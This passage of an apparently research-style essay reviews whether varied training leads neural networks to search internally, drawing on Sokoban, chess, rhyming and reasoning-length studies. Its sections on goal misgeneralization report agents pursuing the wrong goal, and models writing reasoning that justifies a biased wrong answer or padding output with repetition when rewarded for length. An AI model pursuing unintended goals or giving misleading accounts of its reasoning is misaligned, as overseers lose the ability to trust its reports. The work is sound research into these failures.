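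The trained networks behaved much as the full calculation predicted. Some explored and then settled on the better option, while others always chose the safe one, even in lifetimes when it was worse. Close to the boundary, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting settings. Some of these never tried the uncertain option and others learned to explore, so the environment alone did not determine the outcome.

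They found a similar pattern in a maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of 11. Networks trained with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward every time. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. The networks did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one used in training.

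Task diversity therefore makes learning worthwhile only if the agent can learn quickly enough to use what it learns before the episode ends. This is why a long training run made up of short episodes can still produce fixed rules.

### General procedures without search

A learning procedure can be general without being internal search. Ridge regression calculates its weights from the examples with a formula. An induction head looks up what followed a state before, and the copying circuit finds a match. All three work on new tasks, but none compares possible actions. Ridge regression might count as a very limited kind of search by Wentworth's broader definition, but not by Vendrov's, because it compares no candidates.

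The memorizing solution looks slightly more like search than the general one, since it checks a list of stored tasks against the examples. However, the stored tasks are possible explanations of the data, not plans. Replacing memorized solutions with general ones could even reduce the number of candidate explanations a network compares.

Raventós and colleagues compared their network with ridge regression mainly by its predictions, which don't show how the network calculated them. Lange and Sprekeler's maze experiment has a similar limitation. Once their networks had found a large reward, they took a shorter route back to it, and when too few steps remained to reach it again, they went to the small reward instead. Lange and Sprekeler call this a hallmark of model-based behavior. But the networks received a clock signal as part of their input, so they could have learned a direct rule, such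 as "go to the small reward when time is short", without comparing any routes.

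## Do trained networks search and represent goals?

Behavior alone often can't show whether a network compared several routes or followed a direct rule, so researchers have started trying to read a plan from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They then change those numbers to see whether the behavior changes too, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

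### A puzzle-playing network that plans

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in planner or model of the game.

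Its training levels came from Boxoban, a public collection. They all had the same rules and an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets, but the layout of walls, boxes and targets varied. Training lasted 250 million steps.

The agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and applies the same calculation to every square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, so it can reuse a stored procedure, as Vendrov noted of recurrent networks. Its memory has the same shape as the board, so it can easily represent a route square by square.

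Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would represent, for each square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of activations. Probes given only the 32 activations for a square did far better than similar probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

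The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to represent "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. This made the agent walk the long way in 90–99% of trials, depending on the layer, and push a box the long way in 56–81%. With random changes of similar size, it did so in only 28–34% and 4–32% of trials, respectively.

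Extra time also helped the agent. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate, although the board had not changed. During training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point when its plans became readable.

The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, as in bidirectional search. If a puzzle allows three moves at each step and takes ten moves to solve, a forward search may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Two searches that meet in the middle need to examine only about 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

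*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another DRC network. Some connections extend a path by one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place. If two paths from the same box remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

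This network generates candidate paths, evaluates them and chooses one before acting, so it searches in the sense used here. But its connections encode how boxes move in Sokoban, so the search is not general-purpose. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

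### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, a transformer that chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. On puzzles with a single winning line, they replaced the network's activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When this was the square where the player's second move would land, the network often became much less likely to choose the right first move.

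Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. When he disrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the alternative. He also found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal was weak at that distance. The effects varied a lot between types of position, which suggests that the network does not apply the same procedure to every puzzle.

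Sometimes the network finds the right move in an earlier layer but plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the solution but the final output did not. In 87% of these, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the late layers favored safe play. When the researchers counteracted that bias, the network solved 72% of the puzzles.

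In 97% of the puzzles that Leela's network failed, the part that predicts who will win rated the correct move above the one the network chose. A network can therefore contain look-ahead and still choose its move by a heuristic. This differs from the arrangement that Daw and colleagues proposed for rats, in which the more certain of two systems controls behavior.

Leela is also weaker evidence than Sokoban that networks learn to search without being trained on a search's output. Its network learned to predict, in one pass, which moves the program's much slower tree search had examined most, so its look-ahead may come largely from imitating that search.

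### Planning ahead in language models

A language model produces one piece of text at a time, but in a rhyming poem it has to end the line with a suitable word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model more often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

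Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence came from a few examples in one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (adjustable settings). Changing the activations at a single position near the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

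In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the larger models they tested. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of cases. The other models still relied on the last word of the first line. Changing the representation of that word may only change what the model has to rhyme with, so a resulting change in rhyme is weaker evidence of a plan for the next line.

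In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning when its representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", the model must first choose "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an" when it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the representation of the planned noun made "an" less likely. In couplets, however, the larger models prepared a rhyme but did not reliably choose earlier words that led up to it.

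Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they run out of simpler ways to improve. Ordinary training also reduces the pressure to plan, because it supplies the correct earlier words. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own text could increase that pressure, since the model would have to continue from its own mistakes.

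Even the successful cases show little search. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that the model represented more than one possible rhyme, but a model can represent a target word and prepare for it without comparing whole lines.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

Language models train on extremely varied text, yet they solve some problems without a general method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a small set of neurons that favors certain answers, such as those within a range or with a particular pattern of digits. For 47 + 36, one heuristic might favor answers in the 80s and another might favor answers ending in 3. Together they pick 83, although neither adds the numbers.

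Such rules may fail outside the range that training covered. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a small Llama model with extra training in arithmetic. Probes detected the last digit of each number being added, but hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. The paper concludes that limited training can produce orderly representations of numbers without producing an addition rule that extends to larger numbers.

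The heuristics may work across different wordings of a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models turned a word problem into an abstract operation before calculating the answer. A model can therefore combine a fairly general way of understanding problems with narrow ways of solving them.

These results fit Hanna and Ameisen's view that planning in language models is piecemeal, and depends on how common a task is and how much it affects the training score. A varied training set doesn't put equal pressure on every skill. Arithmetic is a small part of most text, so a model may gain more from improving other skills than from replacing arithmetic rules that usually work.

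### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model estimates the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe the state fully and reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities never change. There must be at least two actions, and the agent must not choose among them at random. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps to complete, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If *n* is greater than 1, a researcher can then estimate *P*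 from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open at most *k* times in 100 presses, or for it to open more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If its choice switches when *k* is about 30, the probability must be about 0.3.

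For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the formula gives these maximum errors.

| Longest goal (*n*) | Agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate | Agent achieves at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 steps | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 steps | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue goals that take very many steps. An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need one, because to choose the action most likely to open a door immediately, for example, it only has to know which action is best, not how likely each is to work.

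The requirement to do reasonably well on every goal is demanding, since real agents are good at some tasks and very bad at others. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Even though the agents failed completely at some goals, a similar procedure still recovered a good model when they did well on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also addresses uneven performance, and gives a separate guarantee for each part of an environment that an agent handles well.

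An agent can have a world model without using it to search. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's behavior encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a programmer could run a planner in advance and store the best action for every situation and goal in a table. A researcher could recover the world model's probabilities from the table, even though an agent using it would only look up answers. The table would be enormous if the goals were long and numerous, so Hubinger and colleagues' argument about compression gives a reason to expect search that the theorem does not.

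Richens and colleagues also apply the theorem to animals. They suggest that an animal would need a world model if it had to solve simple navigation problems on the first try because failure could kill it. On this account, we don't need unpredictable food or a complicated social life to explain why such models evolved.

### Which goal does a network learn?

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network could search well for the wrong outcome. In goal misgeneralization, a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

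The standard example is CoinRun, a video game with many computer-generated levels. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skillfully past obstacles to the end of the level, often ignoring the coin. Agents were much better at collecting the coin if it was somewhere else in a small share of their training levels.

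Training on varied obstacles made the agents skillful, but it did not determine whether they would pursue the coin or the end of the level. Suppose the coin is away from the end in a fraction *q* of training levels, and an agent that runs to the end misses the coin in all of those levels. Compared with an agent that seeks the coin, its average loss is *q* times the value of a coin. If *q* is zero, the loss is zero however many training levels there are, so training does not favor the intended goal.

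The CoinRun agents may not have had an explicit goal. A rule such as "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" would produce the same behavior as representing the end of the level as a goal. To find out whether a network has a goal, researchers must identify the standard it uses to evaluate actions.

Such a standard is easier to see in the Sokoban network. Target squares give positive value to paths that reach them, and obstacles give negative value to paths that run into them. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore argue that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer, the first shown to exist. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but they found that the path values don't include the length of the route. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one.

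The mismatch was harmless, but an observer who saw only the network's efficient routes could easily have concluded that it was minimizing its steps. There is less evidence for goals in language models. A planned rhyme represents an outcome, but it lasts for one line and provides little evidence about whether the model has any lasting aim. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents that appear to reason also optimize a goal internally.

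### Searching in writing

A language model can also search outside its activations by writing text, so its search isn't limited to a single forward pass. It can propose a method, check it, find an error and try another. Bush and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, as an example of this self-correction.

Written search is closer to general-purpose optimization than anything in the Sokoban or chess networks, because a model can propose and check candidates in the same way for a proof, a program or a travel plan. It still depends on heuristics, since the network has to propose plausible candidates and recognize bad ones. A model that judges proofs badly could examine hundreds of attempts and choose a wrong one.

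The text may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The answer probably shaped the reasoning rather than resulting from it. Researchers can test for this by altering a step in the text and seeing whether the conclusion changes, much as Bush and colleagues altered the Sokoban agent's plans.

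### The missing experiment

None of these studies establishes that varied training produces search. Bush and colleagues followed one agent through training, and Hanna and Ameisen compared models of different sizes, but neither study varied the number of tasks. The experiments that found thresholds of task diversity tested whether networks memorized, not whether they compared plans. Apparently, nobody has published an experiment that varies task diversity and measures search directly.

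Sokoban would be a good place to test whether training on more varied levels leads networks to search more. Researchers could train identical DRC networks on 100, 10,000 or a million levels, with the same total number of training steps. They could then count the paths each network evaluates, disrupt the competition between those paths and measure the benefit of extra thinking time. Hubinger and colleagues' model predicts more search with more levels, provided the levels need different solutions. If the networks trained on a million levels solved new puzzles better than the others but evaluated no more paths, variety would have improved their heuristics instead.

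## Do evolutionary models of the cost of thinking apply to AI trained by gradient descent?

More varied training could make search more useful, but the biological models also subtract the energy, time and offspring an animal gives up by thinking. A neural network doesn't need food or reproduce, so the models apply to it only if something in its training penalizes search in a similar way.

| | Animals under natural selection | Networks under gradient descent |
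|---|---|---|
| Target of selection | Inherited designs that lead to different numbers of offspring | The weights (adjustable settings) of one network |
| Constitutive cost | Growing and feeding a nervous system | Memory and computing power for a network of that size |
| Operating cost | Energy, time and danger on each occasion | More text to generate, but nothing extra within a single pass |
| Lifetime | Birth to death | One episode or one input |
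| Between-generation change | Offspring face different conditions from their parents | Tasks differ between training episodes |
| Within-lifetime change | Conditions change during a life | The task changes during an episode |
| Who pays | The animal | Developers and users |

The table treats training as the counterpart of evolution, not of an animal's own learning. Zador (2019) supports this comparison in *A critique of pure learning*, arguing that most animal behavior is innate, so a network in training has to acquire both what an animal inherits and what it learns. He suggests that training on labeled examples could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately as "supervised learning". He also warns that "lifetime" and "experience" are not well defined for an artificial network.

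Natural selection and gradient descent also work differently. A gene spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than their rivals do. Gradient descent adjusts a single network by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors. Natural selection continues as long as animals breed, but a network's weights usually stay fixed after its developers release it, so they can't adapt to later changes in the world until the developers train the network again.

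Slow learning also has different consequences for animals and trained networks. Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults. One starts life at 98% of its adult performance, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first species wins because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. A network can perform badly for most of its training without this penalty, since developers use only the finished version. But early mistakes do matter within an episode, which is why Lange and Sprekeler's networks didn't explore when their episodes were short.

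### Size without hunger

A brain's energy use reduces its owner's fitness. Developers usually choose an artificial network's size before training. Gradient descent then reduces the training loss, an error score that does not include the electricity or memory the network uses, so leaving part of the network idle would not improve the score. Heesom-Green and colleagues had to add an energy penalty to their simulations to make network size matter.

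A standard forward pass does about the same number of multiplications whether they compare plans, apply heuristics or achieve nothing, so using the network for search doesn't slow the pass or increase the computation it requires. Search may, as Vendrov argued, take up capacity that a better heuristic could have used.

Some training methods introduce something like a constitutive cost. The closest is the penalty on large weights that made the copying circuit fade in Nguyen and Reddy's model. But this penalty depends on the size of the weights, not on how much computation they perform, so it is a poor substitute for energy use.

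A network's limited depth rules out procedures that need too many steps for one forward pass, but it adds no penalty to procedures that fit.

Developers can also reduce a network's size after training. In pruning, they remove weights that contribute little. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) note in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that standard pruning can remove 90% of a network's weights with minimal loss of accuracy, which suggests that training leaves many unnecessary connections. In distillation, developers train a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Abilities then compete for less space, much as they would in a small brain, but only because the developers chose to make the network smaller.

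### The genomic bottleneck

Natural selection changes a brain only through the genome, which is far too small to list a large brain's connections. Zador estimates the size of this genomic bottleneck in humans. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each letter carries two bits, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or less than 1 gigabyte. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹. The whole wiring diagram would therefore take

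10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Shuvaev and colleagues similarly estimate a gap of five to six orders of magnitude for the human cortex alone.

Small brains have no such bottleneck. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold a complete list of the connections among its 302 neurons more than 2,000 times over. For large brains, the figures may exaggerate the problem. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a simple list of a mouse's brain connections would take up about 10 terabytes, but points out that a list in this format could describe far more brains than it needs to. Real wiring has regularities that a short code can describe.

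Gradient descent has no comparable bottleneck, because it adjusts every weight directly. In a network with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, training determines 14 gigabytes of information, almost 20 times the capacity of the human genome.

This difference matters because a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues call the genome an "information funnel" and think it may have favored brains that search. They see no such funnel in ordinary deep learning, though one might appear if a system had to learn a single method for designing many networks. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov adds that slow connections between the computers training a network could also create a funnel. A commenter thought Vendrov overestimated the importance of the genomic funnel, since search would have been useful to humans anyway.

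Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial bottleneck by training a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger network that recognized handwritten digits. The larger network had 636,010 parameters and the genomic network had 1,973, a compression of about 322-fold. With the generated weights, the larger network was 94% accurate before any further training, compared with about 98% for an ordinary fully trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, the starting accuracy was still 79%.

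The bottleneck thus preserved innate ability, but it did not make networks learn faster. On a harder set of color images, compressed networks started higher and then improved along the same path as ordinary ones. Compression did sometimes help with a new task. A simulated cheetah with compressed starting weights ran normally, while ordinary training often produced odd solutions such as sliding on its back. When gravity increased by 50%, the compressed version adapted faster. Compression can therefore favor reusable structure, but these experiments didn't test whether it favors search, because recognizing a digit or running forward doesn't require comparing plans.

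### Charging for written reasoning

A language model that reasons in writing costs more to run the longer it reasons, because each token (a word or part of a word) takes another pass through the network. Arora and Zanette note in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) that a company may have to run such a model at a loss to match a competitor. But ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, so this expense doesn't affect the training.

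*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model wrote more than 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?", mostly repeating the same steps. An evolutionary model would predict this behavior in an animal that lost nothing by thinking longer.

Developers can add a length penalty to the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a soft constraint, because long answers remain possible but earn less. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a simple version on a model with about 1 billion weights:

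reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens.

After 50 training steps, the average answer to a set of grade-school math problems had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, the average reward still rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the total penalty fell by more than accuracy did. If these were the only two options, any penalty below about 0.0037 per token would have favored the longer answers.

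A harsh enough penalty for long answers can remove almost all useful reasoning. In *ExpThink* (2026), when correct but verbose answers received no more reward than wrong ones, a model with 1.5 billion weights learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong. It solved only 7.92% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition. With a milder penalty, it solved 28.8% and averaged 5,350 tokens.

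But shorter reasoning does not have to be worse. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) cut output by more than 70% with a simple length limit and outperformed earlier methods for shortening reasoning. It attributes the usual loss of accuracy to poor reinforcement learning, not to the simplicity of the penalty. The starting length probably matters too, since a model that writes thousands of tokens has more to cut than one that writes 78.

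### Do models save their reasoning for hard problems?

The biological models predict that an animal will think when the benefit of thinking outweighs the resources it uses. Suppose an AI model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.1 for using 1,000 extra tokens. Those tokens are worth using if they raise the chance of success from 40% to 60%, but not if they raise it from 95% to 96%, or from 1% to 2%. Reasoning should therefore be longest where it most improves the chance of success, which may not be on the hardest problems.

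He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found a similar pattern in three Qwen3 models. They sorted math questions by how often a model solved them. Reasoning length mattered mainly for questions the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct answer. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low regardless of length.

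Several training methods shorten reasoning most on easy problems. Arora and Zanette's method cut tokens by about 50% on grade-school problems, 30% on a harder collection and 16% on AIME problems, with little loss of accuracy. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with AdaptThink, which rewards accuracy and brevity. The table shows its results for a 7-billion-weight model beside those for the flat penalty from *Selective Latent Thinking*. In each pair of rows, the second test is harder.

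| Method | Test | Tokens before and after | Change in tokens | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge | GSM8K | 78 → 29 | −63% | 53.9% → 35.6% |
| Flat charge | GSM-Hard | 97 → 40 | −59% | 15.3% → 8.1% |
| AdaptThink | MATH500 | 4,098 → 2,095 | −49% | 92.6% → 92.0% |
| AdaptThink | AIME 2024 | 12,959 → 10,826 | −16% | 53.8% → 55.0% |
| Hint Tuning | MATH500 | 4,098 → 1,944 | −53% | 92.6% → 92.5% |
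| Hint Tuning | AIME 2024 | 12,959 → 9,899 | −24% | 53.8% → 52.5% |

The flat penalty shortened answers by almost the same proportion on both tests, while AdaptThink and Hint Tuning preserved much more of the reasoning on competition problems than on the other test. The models also differed greatly in size and in the length of their initial answers, so the table can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

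Many of the successful methods penalize reasoning less on hard problems. Xiang and colleagues multiply the penalty per token by the share of attempts in which the model solves the problem. If it solves one problem in 15 of 16 attempts and another in 1 of 16, the penalty per token is 15 times as large on the easier problem. *PACE* (2026) and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also use the solve rate to relax the penalty.

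Arora and Zanette do something similar less directly. They compare each correct answer's length with the lengths of the model's other correct answers to the same question, so an answer of average length loses the same amount of reward whether it has 500 tokens or 15,000. If correct answers typically vary by 100 tokens on one question and 2,000 on another, 100 extra tokens on the first reduce the reward as much as 2,000 on the second.

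Reducing the penalty per token on hard problems has no direct equivalent in a brain, where neurons don't use less energy because a problem is hard. The nearest biological equivalent is a difference in stakes, because cutting the penalty to a tenth gives the model the same incentive as making a correct answer ten times as valuable. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty per token can outweigh the reward for a long correct answer. For example, at 0.0001 per token, a correct solution of 12,000 tokens would incur a penalty of 1.2 for a reward of 1. This is a flaw if hard problems are worth more than easy ones. Otherwise, the model is right to give up when the penalty would exceed the reward.

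Xiang and colleagues divided the number of tokens a model used on the hardest 30% of problems by the number it used on the easiest 30%. The ratio was 2.41 for the original model, so it already wrote more on harder problems without a penalty for length. The ratio rose to 5.35 after training with their penalty, and was 1.01 for a model trained to write an exact number of tokens. The test capped answers at 4,096 tokens, which may have hidden some of the original model's difference between hard and easy problems.

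Other results suggest that models can reserve longer reasoning for hard problems without a length penalty that depends on difficulty. *CRISP* (2026) trains models to match what they write when told to be concise, without estimating difficulty. It shortened answers by 32–57% on a fairly easy test and by 5–38% on AIME problems. In *SmartThinker* (2026), the reduction shrank from the first to the fourth of five difficulty levels, but was larger again at the fifth. The model seems to have stopped using tokens where they rarely led to a correct answer, which fits the biological prediction better than steadily longer reasoning would.

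Length is an imperfect measure of thinking and an even worse measure of search. When He and colleagues rewarded longer answers, models eventually wrote more by repeating themselves. When they rewarded shorter ones, a model with 4 billion weights became more concise at first, but its wrong answers later grew so long that average length rose again. They therefore developed a method that compares the shorter and longer halves of a model's attempts at each question and rewards whichever length works better. The model then used 37% fewer tokens on average than before.

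### Do they save it for new problems?

Evidence about novelty is weaker. Fan and colleagues trained reasoning models on 1,000 math problems. They used a second model, which normally answers without long reasoning, to decide how much reasoning each training solution should include. If the second model could solve a problem alone, the training example gave a direct answer. Otherwise, the example included only as much reasoning as the second model needed, or the full reasoning if nothing less was enough.

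Fan and colleagues then tested the trained models on programming and science questions, which the new training had not covered. Three of the four wrote 17–44% more than before, even though they had become much more concise in math. The researchers take this as evidence that the models adjust to the content of a question. But the same three models also wrote 6–32% more on these questions after training on 1,000 full-length solutions, so some of the increase may be a side effect of additional training. Extra length did not always help, since two of the three became slightly less accurate on the science questions.

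Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested novelty more directly. They trained a transformer on 500,000 mazes, along with a record of each step the search algorithm A* took to solve them, and used the number of steps as an exact measure of difficulty. On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80% of the time and generally wrote more when A* needed more steps.

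On unfamiliar types of maze, this relationship weakened or disappeared. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.02 between the length of the model's output and the length of the A* record. Empty grids should have been the easiest problems, but the model solved only 5 out of 100 and sometimes wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that output length reflected how unfamiliar a maze was, not how much computation it required.

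The experiment shows that a model can write out the steps of a search without being able to search effectively in a new environment. It does not show how a penalty for reasoning affects behavior, because the model learned by imitation, had no reward for being brief or correct, and trained on only one type of maze.

### Which predictions survive?

The best argument for applying the biological models to AI is that their logic does not depend on cells or genes. If a process favors success but penalizes thinking, it should reduce any thinking whose penalty exceeds its contribution to success. Reasoning models fit this prediction, since they overthink when training does not penalize longer text and write less when it does.

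The best argument against applying these models to AI is that developers choose the penalty for longer reasoning. When they lower it for hard problems and the model then reasons longer on them, the experiment mostly confirms that the penalty works. It doesn't show that a general pressure to save resources would have produced the same behavior. Hubinger and colleagues call their own comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny.

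The predictions about the resources used each time an organism thinks also apply to AI when the reward penalizes the resources it uses to reason. A larger penalty should lead to less reasoning, particularly where reasoning rarely changes the answer. The predicted effect of a short lifetime also applies to short episodes.

Other predictions need a term for how much of the real cost reaches the training reward. More reasoning is worthwhile in training when

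(increase in the chance of success) × (value of success) > *λ* × (cost of the extra reasoning).

Here *λ* is 1 if the reward includes the full cost of thinking and 0 if it ignores that cost. Suppose a success is worth 1, and another 1,000 tokens raise the chance of success by 0.01 but cost 0.02. An animal facing the same tradeoff should stop, since it bears the full cost. Training with *λ* = 0 favors continuing, as does training with *λ* = 0.25, which reduces the penalty to 0.005. Developers can also make *λ* depend on the problem, as Xiang and colleagues effectively did.

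Constitutive costs, the costs of maintaining the capacity to think whether or not it is used, need a similar adjustment. A large network is more expensive for its developers, but that expense affects training only through weight penalties or the network size they choose. Models of when learning replaces fixed rules also need a term for how quickly training finds each solution, because a network can learn a general solution before it runs out of room to memorize.

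The expensive brain hypothesis fails for ordinary training because a network does not have to find food to support its size. For the same reason, an unused ability should not disappear merely because maintaining it takes resources. The argument that a small genome forces brains to use compact general procedures also fails when training sets every weight directly. In the maze experiments, the model wrote more on unfamiliar problems, but the extra writing did not help it solve them, which contradicts any simple prediction that novelty will lead to useful deliberation.
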